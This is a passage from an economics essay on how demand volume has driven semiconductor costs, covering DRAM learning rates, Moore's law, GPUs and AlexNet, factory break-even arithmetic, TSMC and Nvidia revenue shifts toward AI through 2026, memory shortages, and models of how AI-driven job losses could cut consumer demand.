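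The Pentagon responded in 1979 with a programme to develop very fast chips of its own. The expected cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion. By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit boards with the new chips. Companies that had stayed out of the programme, including Intel, were developing comparable chips for commercial customers.

A billion dollars paid for advanced chips but didn't bring down their price, because the Pentagon wanted many specialised types in small numbers. Some manufacturers told the government that only commercial volumes would make such chips cheap enough for wide use. The government could lead the industry in the 1960s because the industry was tiny. The $4 million the government spent in 1962 was the entire market.

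### Learning to make memory chips

By the 1970s, memory chips were the product that companies made in the largest numbers with the newest methods. The main type, dynamic random access memory (DRAM), holds the data that a computer is working on. When a company starts making a new generation of these chips, as many as 90% may be faulty. With enough experience, the company reduces that share to less than 10%. If a silicon wafer costs $1,000 to process and holds 200 chips, each good chip costs $50 when 10% of them work and $5.56 when 90% do.

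This kind of learning has a limit, because the share of good chips cannot exceed 100%. Once that limit is reached, large savings have to come from a new generation of chips that fits more memory onto the same area of silicon.

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the learning with quarterly data on 32 companies and seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. They had no figures for what each chip cost to make, so they inferred costs from prices and market shares. In their model, a company with a larger share of the market earns a larger margin. With the demand elasticity they assumed, a company with 18% of the market earns a margin of 10%, so if the chip sells for $10, its cost is $9. (This cost is net of the future savings that come from the experience of making one more chip.)

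They found an average learning rate of 20%, below the 28% that the industry usually quoted. They also estimated how much companies learned from their rivals' production, by defining a company's experience as:

experience = own output + s × rivals' output

Here s is the fraction of a rival's chip that counts toward a company's own experience. It was estimated at about 0.3 for rivals both at home and abroad. Because s is less than 1, costs depend on how many companies share the total volume. If five companies have each made 10 million chips, each has the experience of 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22 million chips, more than half of it from rivals. At a 20% learning rate, a single company that had made all 50 million would have costs about 23% lower.

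Irwin and Klenow's data do not fully separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. When they added a time trend, the average learning rate fell only slightly, to 18%, but the rates for some generations changed a lot. The rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18% to 1%, while the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 19% to 32%. Harald Gruber had found in 1992 that learning in DRAM was not significant once he allowed for time and current output.

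Experience making one generation of chips usually helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow found that it carried over meaningfully in only two of seven cases. Seven companies with no experience of the previous generation entered the market with the 64-kilobit generation, while five established companies left.

If learning starts over with each generation of chips, weak demand raises costs less than Wright's law suggests. Suppose every generation sells half as many chips as it otherwise would, at the same 20% learning rate. Chips then cost 25% more than they would have, but the gap does not widen as long as new generations keep arriving on schedule. If costs fall by 30% a year, this is a delay of about seven months.

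Other evidence points to more carry-over. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found pervasive learning between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, studied chips other than memory, using 17,089 survey responses from companies that ordered them between 2004 and 2019. The learning rate was 4.5% when they counted only a producer's output of the same type of chip as experience, 12% when they added its other types of chip, and 22% when they also added foreign producers' output.

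Goldberg and colleagues find that producers who adopt a technology late start with lower prices than the pioneers did, which they count as part of their evidence for learning across borders. For example, Chinese chips with 90-nanometre features entered the market well below the price of Taiwanese and Japanese ones. They take this as a sign that the Chinese factories had learned from earlier producers, though they could not rule out temporary subsidies as the cause. They adjusted for changes over time that affected all chips alike, but an improvement that would have happened anyway in one type of chip could still look like learning.

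### Why prices fell faster than Moore's law implied

Much of the fall in chip prices came from new generations rather than from practice with old ones. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild and later a founder of Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year. He later slowed this to every two years, and the version that caught on, Moore's law, was 18 months. It is a prediction about the number of components, not about cost, so Flamm worked out what it implies for cost:

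cost per component = (cost per area of silicon × area of the chip) / components per chip

In his account, a new generation of manufacturing equipment arrived about every three years and made each feature 30% smaller, which halved the area of each component. Processing a given area of good silicon still cost about the same, so the cost per component halved every three years, a decline of 21% a year.

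Actual prices fell faster than that, by about 30% a year between 1974 and 1995, after adjusting for quality.

| Average annual fall in price | 1975–85 | 1985–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 37.5% | 26.7% |
| DRAM | 40.4% | 19.9% |

Flamm suspected that the gap came mainly from the assumption that chips double in area each generation. Better design let manufacturers fit the extra components into less space. If the area had grown by only 40% per generation, the same calculation would give a fall of 30% a year, close to the actual rate. Flamm's *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021) puts the fall in the cost of making a transistor at 20% to 30% a year for as long as Moore's law lasted.

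Flamm's calculation leaves out learning and has no term for the number of chips sold. But volume still mattered, because a company had to sell enough chips to pay for the new equipment. DRAM was the highest-volume advanced product, and companies usually installed each new generation of equipment in their DRAM factories first, so anyone who bought a computer with more memory helped pay for that equipment.

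Price is a poor guide to cost over shorter periods, as it was for batteries in 2026. DRAM prices fell by only 12% a year from 1991 to 1995, when demand for personal computers surged, and then by 64% a year from 1995 to 1998. Manufacturing costs probably didn't change pace so abruptly. Trade policy also distorted prices. A 1986 agreement between the United States and Japan led Japanese companies to cut production. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this affected two generations of DRAM about as much as a 25% rise in the companies' costs would have.

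### Personal computers against supercomputers

From the 1970s to the early 1990s, most of the fastest computers had processors designed specially for them. Cray Research, the best-known maker, sold about a hundred of its first model, the Cray-1, which came out in 1976 and cost several million dollars. The customers were mainly government laboratories, weather services, and oil and aircraft companies. They were rich and cared more about speed than price, but there were few of them.

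By 1995 companies were selling roughly 60 million personal computers a year. If a new processor cost $100 million to design, the design cost would be $1.67 per computer when spread over 60 million computers, compared with $10,000 per processor when spread over 10,000 supercomputer processors. Intel could therefore afford a much larger design team than a supercomputer maker, release new processors more often and still charge far less.

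A single microprocessor was slower than a Cray processor, so supercomputer builders connected thousands of them. If a microprocessor does a tenth of the work at a thirtieth of the price, ten of them do the same work for a third of the money. It took years to write software that could divide the work without the processors spending much of their time waiting for one another.

ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, was the first computer to perform more than a trillion calculations per second. It used about 9,000 Pentium Pro processors, the same chips Intel sold for office computers. By then Seymour Cray's second company had gone bankrupt, and the workstation maker Silicon Graphics had bought Cray Research.

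A government could still get a fast machine without relying on mass-produced processors if it paid enough. Japan's Earth Simulator was the fastest computer in the world from 2002 to 2004. It used processors that NEC had designed for supercomputers, and it cost several hundred million dollars. An American machine that used adapted versions of mass-produced processors then overtook it.

Offices bought a large share of personal computers, and only about half of American households owned one by 2000. These office purchases still depended on broad demand, since companies bought computers for millions of employees and would have needed fewer if fewer people had office jobs.

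### Graphics cards and deep learning

Graphics processing units (GPUs) followed the same pattern, this time with consumers as the main customers. A video game has to calculate the colour of millions of points on the screen many times a second, and the calculation for one point rarely depends on its neighbours. Companies such as Nvidia therefore built chips that do many simple calculations at once. Neural networks, the systems behind most modern AI, also consist largely of multiplications and additions that a chip can do at the same time.

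In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use its graphics cards for calculations other than graphics. Ordinary gaming cards could run it, so researchers did not need special hardware.

The best-known result was AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained at the University of Toronto in 2012. It learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from 1.2 million examples. Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming cards that went on sale in 2010 for $499 each. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right answer for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up in that year's competition. The result persuaded many researchers to switch to neural networks and GPUs.

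The researchers could not have paid to develop the chip themselves. Nvidia spent more than $1 billion on research and development in the year to January 2013, and most of its revenue came from graphics chips for personal computers. If a thousand research groups had each bought two GTX 580 cards, they would have spent about $1 million in total, less than a thousandth of that budget.

Earlier neural-network chips had no such customers. Around 1990 several companies, including Intel, sold chips designed for neural networks. These chips were fast for their time, but few people bought them, and ordinary microprocessors improved so quickly that the specialized chips soon lost their advantage.

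Someone might still have built a good AI chip without the gamers, only later. Google had trained a large network in 2012 on 1,000 ordinary computers with 16,000 processor cores in total, so researchers could train large networks without graphics cards. But in 2013 a Stanford-led group trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics cards. Without the cards, experiments like AlexNet would have cost far more, and fewer groups could have tried them.

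People who pay $500 for a graphics card are usually better off than average, but there are millions of them. They are more like the well-off supermarket shoppers in Jaravel's research than the top 1%. Nvidia also used related designs in cheaper cards, so people who spent $100 or $200 helped cover the same development costs.

### How many chips pay for a factory

Chip factories cost much more than chip designs. An advanced factory now costs more than $10 billion, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist. The blog also describes Rock's law, which holds that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Moore credited the rule to Arthur Rock, an Intel board member.

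Slomovic put the cost of a first-rate memory factory in 1988 at $200 million. Under Rock's law, that would have risen to more than $100 billion by 2025. If the actual cost is between $10 billion and $20 billion, it has doubled only once every five and a half to six and a half years, roughly, but has still grown 50-fold to 100-fold before adjusting for inflation.

A company has to commit this money years before it knows how many chips it will sell. Suppose a new factory and the manufacturing process for it cost $20 billion together, and each chip then costs another $40 to make. The previous generation of chips does the same work for $100, so customers will not pay more than that for the new one. Ignoring interest, the company's cost per chip depends on how many it sells over the factory's life:

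| Chips sold | Factory and process, per chip | Total cost per chip | Worth building? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | $20 | $60 | Yes |
| 500 million | $40 | $80 | Yes |
| 333 million | $60 | $100 | Breaks even |
| 250 million | $80 | $120 | No |

The break-even point has a simple formula, where F is the fixed cost, v is the most that customers will pay for a chip, and c is the cost of making one more:

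minimum sales = F / (v − c)

The minimum here is $20 billion / ($100 − $40), or about 333 million chips. If the next factory and process cost twice as much and nothing else changes, the minimum doubles to about 667 million. The industry can keep building new generations only if it sells more chips or each generation is worth more to customers.

A small fall in demand can matter much more at this threshold than under gradual learning. Suppose manufacturers have already made 1 billion chips, and expected sales over the coming years fall from 350 million to 315 million. Under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, the eventual cost per chip rises only from about $90.80 to $91.60. In the factory example, the same fall takes sales below the minimum, so the company doesn't build the factory.

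Buyers would notice little at first, because at 350 million chips the new generation would have cost $97 per chip instead of $100. They would lose more later, because a factory that has paid for itself can keep making chips for $40 each, and companies run old production lines for many years after newer ones open. The generation after the new one would also have built on the abandoned process.

Different customers can share the fixed cost. Suppose phone makers and data centres each want 250 million of the new chips. Neither group buys enough alone, but together they bring the cost down to $80 per chip. If households then stop buying phones, the data centres would have to pay $120 per chip to get the new generation. They might agree if the new chip ran faster or saved enough electricity. If they would pay $160, the minimum order falls to 167 million chips, which is fewer than they already want.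 A smaller group of customers can therefore replace a mass market if each chip is worth more to them.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) shares costs in this way by making chips for many companies that have no factories, including Nvidia, whose GTX 580 came from a TSMC factory. Conversable Economist reports that TSMC usually puts 30% to 50% of its revenue back into factories and equipment. Each $10 billion in lost sales would leave it with $3 billion to $5 billion less to invest, unless it borrowed more or raised its prices.

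A fall in demand can also drive out producers before it stops progress. Suppose three companies each build the $20 billion factory and split sales of 1 billion chips equally, at a cost of about $100 per chip. If sales fall to 500 million and only one company stays, its cost falls to $80 per chip because there are no duplicate factories to pay for, though without competitors it might still charge $100. GlobalFoundries, then one of the largest contract chip makers, abandoned its 7-nanometre process in 2018 because it did not expect enough customers to justify the investment. TSMC and Samsung went ahead with theirs, and GlobalFoundries' largest customer, AMD, moved its advanced chips to TSMC.

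The chip industry as a whole has occasionally passed up a way to cut costs. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that moving to larger wafers saves about 30% per chip, and manufacturers planned for years to move from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers. They shelved the plan in the mid-2010s. Developing the new machines would have cost many billions of dollars, and only a few chip makers were big enough to buy them.

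## Who pays for advanced chips now, and what has happened to their price

Smartphones accounted for nearly half of TSMC's revenue in 2020. By the third quarter of 2026 their share had fallen to 21%, and 68% came from high-performance computing (HPC), according to 黃 (2026), in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. HPC is mainly AI chips and other data-centre processors, but it also includes desktop and laptop processors, according to TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter, its best quarter in history*.

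The table multiplies these shares by TSMC's total revenue. The shares for the third quarter of 2025 come from Tom's Hardware.

| Period | Total revenue per quarter | HPC | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 average | $11.4 billion | $3.8 billion (33%) | $5.5 billion (48%) |
| 2022 average | $19.0 billion | $7.8 billion (41%) | $7.4 billion (39%) |
| 2024 average | $22.5 billion | $11.5 billion (51%) | $7.9 billion (35%) |
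| Third quarter, 2025 | $33.1 billion | $18.9 billion (57%) | $9.9 billion (30%) |
| Third quarter, 2026 | $46.7 billion | $31.8 billion (68%) | $9.8 billion (21%) |

TSMC's smartphone revenue was about the same in late 2026 as a year earlier, so AI orders came on top of phone orders. High-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, accounted for roughly 95% of TSMC's revenue growth over that year. Without any smartphone orders, TSMC's revenue in the late 2026 quarter would still have been about $37 billion, more than its total a year earlier.

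Nvidia's sales have shifted even further towards data centres. In the year to January 2022, it still earned more from gaming ($12.5 billion) than from data centres ($10.6 billion). In the quarter to October 2025, gaming brought in $4.3 billion of its $57.0 billion revenue, according to Futurum Research's *NVIDIA Q3 FY 2026* (2025). A year later, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion quarterly revenue, or about 93% (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). The other $8.2 billion came from "edge computing", which covers everything outside data centres and now includes gaming, so Nvidia no longer reports gaming separately.

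Gamers paid for much of Nvidia's research before AlexNet, but they could not do so now. Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* for the three months to April 2026 reports research and development spending of $6.3 billion. Sales outside data centres were $6.4 billion in the same period, so research alone would have used nearly all of that revenue.

### A few very large customers

The largest cloud and internet companies, often called hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Smaller AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The hyperscalers' share of data-centre sales fell from 69% a year earlier to 56%, based on the earlier figures in Nvidia's revenue slides. Demand has therefore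 become a little less concentrated, although some smaller cloud companies rent their chips to the same few AI developers and hyperscalers.

Sales look very concentrated among a few customers. In mid-2025, two customers accounted for 39% of Nvidia's quarterly revenue, up from 25% for the top two a year before (Fortune, 2025). In the six months to July 2026, the first half of Nvidia's 2027 financial year, three customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% (EconoTimes, *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales*).

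These figures refer to direct customers. Nvidia's *Segment Information* explains that these include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies, and that cloud companies often buy through the distributors and server makers. A server maker with 16% of sales may therefore be filling orders for several cloud companies, and one cloud company may buy through several server makers. In either case, a few firms decide how many AI chips the world makes.

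Nvidia also promises to buy from its suppliers far in advance. Its supply commitments rose in a single quarter from $279 billion to $390 billion, more than three times its revenue for that quarter. The government's advance payments gave chip makers a similar reason to expand in the 1960s.

### Where the buyers get their money

At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data-centre products a year. If 100 million people each paid $20 a month for a chatbot, that would be $24 billion a year, about 6% of those sales. Household subscriptions are important to some AI companies, but they can't be paying for most of the chips.

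In 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, earned roughly 70% of its revenue from consumers, while its rival Anthropic earned roughly 80% from businesses. Business use has grown quickly since, especially in programming. *The AI economy could crash on mounting chip costs* (Lichtenberg and Kumar, 2026) reports that Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and that Microsoft cancelled most of its direct licences for Anthropic's coding tool after employees used it so much that it became too expensive. So businesses may buy a lot of AI, but their budgets limit how much they can buy.

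The hyperscalers pay for many of their chips with profits from older businesses. Advertising brought in nearly all of Meta's revenue in 2025 and roughly three-quarters of Alphabet's, and Amazon earns money from online shopping as well as cloud computing. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. Not all of that is for chips, but the total is far more than any AI start-up earns from its customers. Much of the profit that pays for these chips depends on household spending, including by households that never pay for AI.

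Investors and lenders supply the rest. Lichtenberg and Kumar write that debt pays for a large share of chip spending, partly through private lenders and separate companies set up to own the chips, but they give no figure. They also worry about circular deals. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends it all on computing from the same company. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid anything.

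| Source of money | Likely response if household incomes fell |
|---|---|
| Household subscriptions | Some people cancel or move to cheaper or free versions |
| Businesses that buy AI | Firms that sell to households cut back; firms that replace staff with AI may spend more |
| Advertising and online shopping | Profits fall soon after household spending does |
| Investors | They keep paying as long as they expect large profits later |
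| Lenders | They keep lending until borrowers look unable to repay, then may stop suddenly |

Advertising is probably the fastest way for changes in household incomes to affect chip orders. American advertising spending fell by more than 10% in 2009, while nominal GDP fell by about 2%. But a company with large cash reserves could keep ordering chips through such a year if it believed AI would eventually be profitable.

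Debt could make a fall in orders much sharper. Many lenders accept AI chips as security for their loans. Lichtenberg and Kumar argue that if a borrower defaults, the lender may sell the chips, which lowers the value of everyone else's and makes other loans look unsafe. Nvidia would then sell fewer new chips because they would have to compete with cheap second-hand ones. This part of their opinion piece is a warning about what could happen.

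### Why prices rose in 2026

Prices normally fall as factories make more chips, but in 2026 customers wanted more than the factories could make. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company was still "supply constrained", and Amazon's Andy Jassy expected the shortage to last through 2027, according to Tunguz.

In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a new process, building the factories and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years. TSMC raised its 2026 capital expenditure budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion and announced another $100 billion for factories in Arizona, but most of that spending will not increase chip output for some time.

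A surge in demand can raise prices now and lower costs later. As a made-up example, suppose factories have made 4 million chips so far and can make 1 million a year. Each chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $20,000. Demand then surges, and the price rises to $35,000, where customers want only the 1 million chips a year that factories can make. After two years, new factories open and output doubles to 2 million a year.

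At a 20% learning rate, the cost per chip after the third year is $8,000, compared with about $8,350 without the surge, so customers paid up to $15,000 more per chip for a cost saving of about $350. After ten years, the cost is about $5,800 instead of $6,700. Buyers eventually get this benefit if competition returns, but a company that rents chips for a single year pays the higher price without getting the benefit.

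The shortage spread to ordinary products through memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips. A gigabyte of HBM uses about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, so when manufacturers switch production lines to HBM, the supply of memory for phones and computers falls by much more than the supply of HBM rises. Samsung raised the contract price of a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, a 60% increase.

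A small loss of supply can cause a large price rise because people who need memory have no substitute. If a 1% price increase reduces purchases by only 0.3%, a 10% fall in supply raises the price by about 42%:

0.9 = p^(−0.3), so p = 0.9^(−1/0.3) ≈ 1.42

The rise in memory prices increases the price of cheap devices by a larger percentage. Suppose a $200 phone contains $30 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $60. If memory doubles in price and manufacturers pass on the increase, the $200 phone becomes 15% more expensive and the $1,000 phone 6%.

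In early 2026, market researchers expected sales of phones and personal computers to fall that year. Wei said in July that rising component prices and economic uncertainty were hurting consumer products and price-sensitive customers. Lichtenberg and Kumar explain that AI chips and other chips often share production lines, and that manufacturers prefer AI chips because they earn more from them. AI companies were therefore taking chips away from households before any large loss of wages, the reverse of the original worry that AI would suffer because households stopped buying.

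Older AI chips became more expensive too. Patel said in his 2026 interview with Imas and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, that an H100 cost more to rent than it had three years earlier. Nvidia released the H100 in 2022 and has since released much faster chips. The rent on an old chip normally falls, because customers can get more done per dollar on a new one.

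Patel's explanation is that better AI models make an hour on the same chip worth more. If a model from 2023 could do $3 worth of work in an hour and a newer one can do $10 worth, customers will bid more for the hour. The rent stays higher only while chips are scarce, because otherwise competition among cloud companies would push it down towards the cost of running the chip.

### Revenue that comes from prices

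A shortage also makes revenue a poor guide to how many chips factories are making. Hutcheson, of the research firm TechInsights, argues in *Dr. Strange-AI-Guys, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that higher prices now account for most of the growth in chip sales. He estimates that the market is growing only 11% a year after adjusting for price increases. If sales grew 60% before that adjustment and 11% after it, for example, prices would have risen by 44%.

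He adds that sales of chip-making equipment have grown slowly, which supports the argument because a rapid increase in output should eventually require many more machines. His explanation is partly the shortage but mostly two longer-lasting changes, the end of Moore's law and the rise of the hyperscalers.

An 11% rise in volume could still mean a much larger rise in computing power, since each new AI chip does far more work than the one it replaces, and a price index may not fully capture that improvement. But Wright's law depends on the number of units produced, so a year of 40% revenue growth may add little production experience if most of the growth came from higher prices. The extra profit can still pay for research and new factories.

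### What buyers pay and what chips cost to make

Before the shortage, Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of AI hardware improved by about 30% a year, a rate that doubles the computing power a dollar buys about every two and a half years. Nvidia's main data-centre chips give a rough check on this estimate. Nvidia does not publish prices, so the table uses approximate market prices. The Blackwell price is based on Lichtenberg and Kumar's comparison with a new Tesla Model 3.

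| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Approximate price | Billion operations per second, per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | $12,000 | 26 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | $30,000 | 33 |
| Blackwell (B200) | 2024 | 2,500 | $40,000 | 63 |

This is an improvement of about 2.4 times in four years, or 25% a year, a little below Epoch AI's estimate. This figure covers only 16-bit calculations. Newer chips gain more on the shorter numbers that many AI models now use, and they have faster memory, so the real improvement for AI could be larger.

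The price includes the seller's profit, which has grown. Gross margin is the share of the price left after paying the direct cost of the product, so:

price = cost / (1 − gross margin)

Nvidia's gross margin was 65% in the year to January 2022 and 75% in the quarter to October 2026. For every dollar that a product cost Nvidia, customers paid about $2.85 in the earlier period and $3.97 in the later one, or 39% more. If this change applied fully to the chips in the table, their performance per dollar of Nvidia's cost would have improved by about 35% a year, compared with 25% per dollar customers paid. The true difference is probably smaller, because part of the change in margin came from selling fewer gaming cards, which are less profitable.

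TSMC's profit is part of Nvidia's cost. TSMC's gross margin rose from 59.5% to 66.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, its finance chief, Wendell Huang, attributed the latest increase mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. Higher volume should bring such savings, but TSMC kept much of them instead of passing them on to buyers.

High margins mean prices could fall a long way even if chips became no cheaper to make. If weak demand forced Nvidia to accept a margin of 60% instead of 75%, its prices would fall by 37%. An AI company that still had money would get more computing power per dollar in the first years of a slump.

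Nvidia's costs have also started to rise. The company expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led it to revise its pricing for the following financial year. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, combines processors with large amounts of memory and networking equipment, so buying memory at 2026 prices raises Nvidia's costs even if its engineers have become better at making the rest.

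The deeper problem is the cost of the silicon. In Flamm's calculation of Moore's law, transistors got cheaper because the cost of a given area of silicon stayed about the same while more transistors fit into it. Hutcheson (2025) argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* that transistors have stopped getting cheaper because the cost per area is now rising faster than the number of transistors that fit into it. TSMC says its next main process, A14, will fit close to 20% more transistors into the same area than its 2-nanometre process. If a finished wafer costs 30% more, each transistor will cost about 8% more.

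Chips can still become better value, because A14 is also meant to run 10% to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. Designers can find further gains by using numbers with fewer bits, connecting chips more closely or leaving out circuits that AI doesn't need. These gains depend more on research, which revenue funds, than on the number of wafers processed.

Trammell described Moore's law from the buyers' side, saying that "every 18 months, the value of computation halves". A chip's price depends on the least valuable use for which someone will still buy one. As factories made more transistors, people put them to less and less valuable uses, so the price fell. On this reading, chips became cheap partly because the world was running out of urgent uses for computing power.

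This is compatible with the ordinary account of Moore's law, because the value of computation and the cost of supplying it can both fall. It also helps explain the price of the H100. If AI has created valuable new uses faster than factories can add chips, the price can rise even while engineers keep improving the chips. By the same reasoning, a sudden loss of demand would make computing cheaper without any technical progress.

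Buyers got an estimated 25% to 30% more computing power per dollar each year until about 2024 and have probably gained more slowly since. Some renters now get less per dollar than they did before. Manufacturers' costs per operation have probably kept falling, though by less than they would have if transistors were still getting cheaper.

### Where consumer devices still matter

AI demand has already replaced consumer demand as the main source of revenue and revenue growth for the most advanced chips, though the shift has been smaller in volume. Phones still bring in a fifth of TSMC's revenue and are especially important when a new process is starting up.

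The reason is the size of the chips. Suppose a new process leaves 0.2 faults per square centimetre, spread at random, and a single fault ruins a chip. The share of good chips is then:

yield = e^(−area × faults per unit of area)

At first, the yield is 82% for a phone processor of 1 square centimetre and 20% for an AI chip of 8 square centimetres. After engineers reduce faults to 0.05 per square centimetre, the yields rise to 95% and 67%. Manufacturers can save some faulty AI chips by switching off the damaged parts, but small chips are still much easier to sell while engineers are learning to reduce faults.

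Apple's phone processors were among the first chips made with the improved 3-nanometre process that TSMC began using in 2025, when Nvidia's Blackwell still used an older process. Phone buyers therefore helped pay for manufacturing experience that later benefited AI chips. AI companies could take over this role by accepting low yields or dividing their processors into smaller chips, but this would cost them more.

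Older processes depend more on ordinary products. Processes older than 7 nanometres bring in 21% of TSMC's wafer revenue, and Wei said that demand for them was weak outside areas such as power-management chips and image sensors. A loss of car and phone sales could hurt these factories badly. The effect on AI would be indirect, since data centres also need power-management chips, though these don't require the newest process.

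Phones and computers also still use a large part of the world's ordinary memory, and their buyers share the cost of developing each new generation of DRAM with AI companies. Orders for phone and computer chips help to fund research at the Dutch company ASML as well. Every company that makes leading-edge processors buys its most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on the silicon, from ASML, and memory makers buy them too.

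While factories are full, though, fewer phone sales would probably give AI companies more chips. TSMC can move capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre processes and is already converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips. If phone orders fell by half and TSMC could fill the gap with HPC orders at similar prices, its HPC output would rise by about 15%. Some of that capacity would not be suitable for AI chips, which also need memory and packaging that may be scarce.

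This effect lasts only as long as AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. TSMC plans to start volume production on its A14 process in 2028, and Wei said both phone makers and AI companies were interested in it. If the shortage is over by then, TSMC may need the phone makers' orders again to pay for the new factories.

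## What job losses from AI would do to demand

Most phone buyers live on wages, so they would buy less if AI replaced a large part of the workforce. But employers would keep the money they saved on wages, pass it on to shareholders or use it to lower prices, and the effect on demand depends on where that money goes next.

### A model in which output halves

Imas put numbers on the worst case. In his model, companies produce only what someone wants to buy, so output equals spending. Households consume a fixed baseline amount plus a fraction of their income, and at first nobody invests. This gives:

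output = baseline consumption / (1 − average propensity to consume)

The average here is the marginal propensity to consume of workers and owners, weighted by their shares of income. If workers receive 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners receive 40% and spend 20 cents, the average is 0.62. With a baseline of 38, output is 38 / (1 − 0.62), or 100.

AI then cuts the labour share to 5%, and the average propensity falls to 0.235. A 30% fall in prices lets people buy more, but they have nearly all they want, so the baseline rises only to 40. Output is now 40 / 0.765, or about 52.

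Output falls this far because each dollar someone spends becomes another person's income. When people spend 62 cents of every dollar they receive, one dollar of baseline spending leads to $2.63 of output in total, compared with $1.31 when they spend 23.5 cents.

The result depends heavily on satiation. With a baseline of 40, output drops below 100 once the labour share falls below about 57%. If cheaper goods and new products raised the baseline to 80, output would be at least 100 even with no wages.

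### What happens to the owners' savings

In this version, the money that owners don't spend simply drops out of the economy. Imas calls this a strong assumption and relaxes it by letting companies invest. Suppose they invest 15% of output. His figures then imply a baseline of 23, and output before and after the loss of wages is:

23 / (1 − 0.62 − 0.15) = 100

23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15) ≈ 37

Output falls further than before because companies invest less when they sell less, and Imas finds that the capital stock shrinks by a similar proportion. But these numbers assume that companies keep investing the same 15% when owners have far more money to invest. The same formula gives very different results if they invest more:

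| Share of output invested | Output with a 5% labour share |
|---|---|
| 15% | 37 |
| 30% | 49 |
| 45% | 73 |
| 53.5% | 100 |

Normally, when people want to save more, interest rates fall and companies borrow the extra savings to invest. Imas's low result requires this adjustment to fail. Interest rates cannot fall far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay to lend. If companies see so few customers that they won't invest enough even at the lowest possible rate, output falls until people save no more than companies want to invest.

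Imas thinks this is unlikely to happen in full because it depends on several assumptions that might each make sense alone but probably wouldn't all hold at once. Owners would have to refuse to invest even though they already have all they want to consume. AI would have to replace nearly all workers, although many jobs need a physical presence, personal trust or a legally responsible human. Governments would also have to do nothing while it happened.

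### Why companies would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies would keep laying off workers even if mass layoffs would shrink everyone's market. The following example uses the paper's illustrative figures, scaled to a wage of $100 per task.

Suppose seven companies sell in the same market. AI can do a $100 task for $30, so automating it saves $70. The worker who loses the task replaces 30% of the lost $100 wage through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the industry's sales by $35. The seven companies share that loss equally, so the one that automated the task loses only $5 in sales.

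Some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into a company's work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest. The share of tasks that companies automate is then:

acting alone: (70 − 5) / 100 = 65%

acting together: (70 − 35) / 100 = 35%

Compared with no automation, profit per task rises by about $1.60 when the seven companies act separately and $6.10 when they act together. So automating too much hurts the owners as well as the workers. But no company gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when its rivals lay off workers, and it would give up its own savings. An agreement among the seven would fail because each would gain by breaking it.

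Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas therefore favour a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that the company's rivals lose. Here the tax is $30, and a company that pays it would stop automating at 35%. A universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone the same amount, would raise sales but leave the saving from each automated task unchanged. A tax on profits would take the same fraction whatever the company did, so its best choice would stay the same. Retraining workers and giving them shares would help only partly. The government could spend the revenue from the automation tax on retraining, and the tax could shrink as more people found good new jobs.

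In this model, the number of units produced never falls, which is the most important feature for the cost of technology. In the basic version, a task produces one unit whether a person or a machine does it, so the industry makes as much as before and sells it at a lower price. Under Wright's law, it would gain experience just as fast, although lower profits might leave it with less to spend on research.

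The owners in the model also never invest their profits. In an extension, they spend some of their profits on the industry's products, which narrows the gap only a little. If they spent half, the companies above would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. Owners could make up for more of the lost sales by ordering new machines, but most of that spending would go to other industries.

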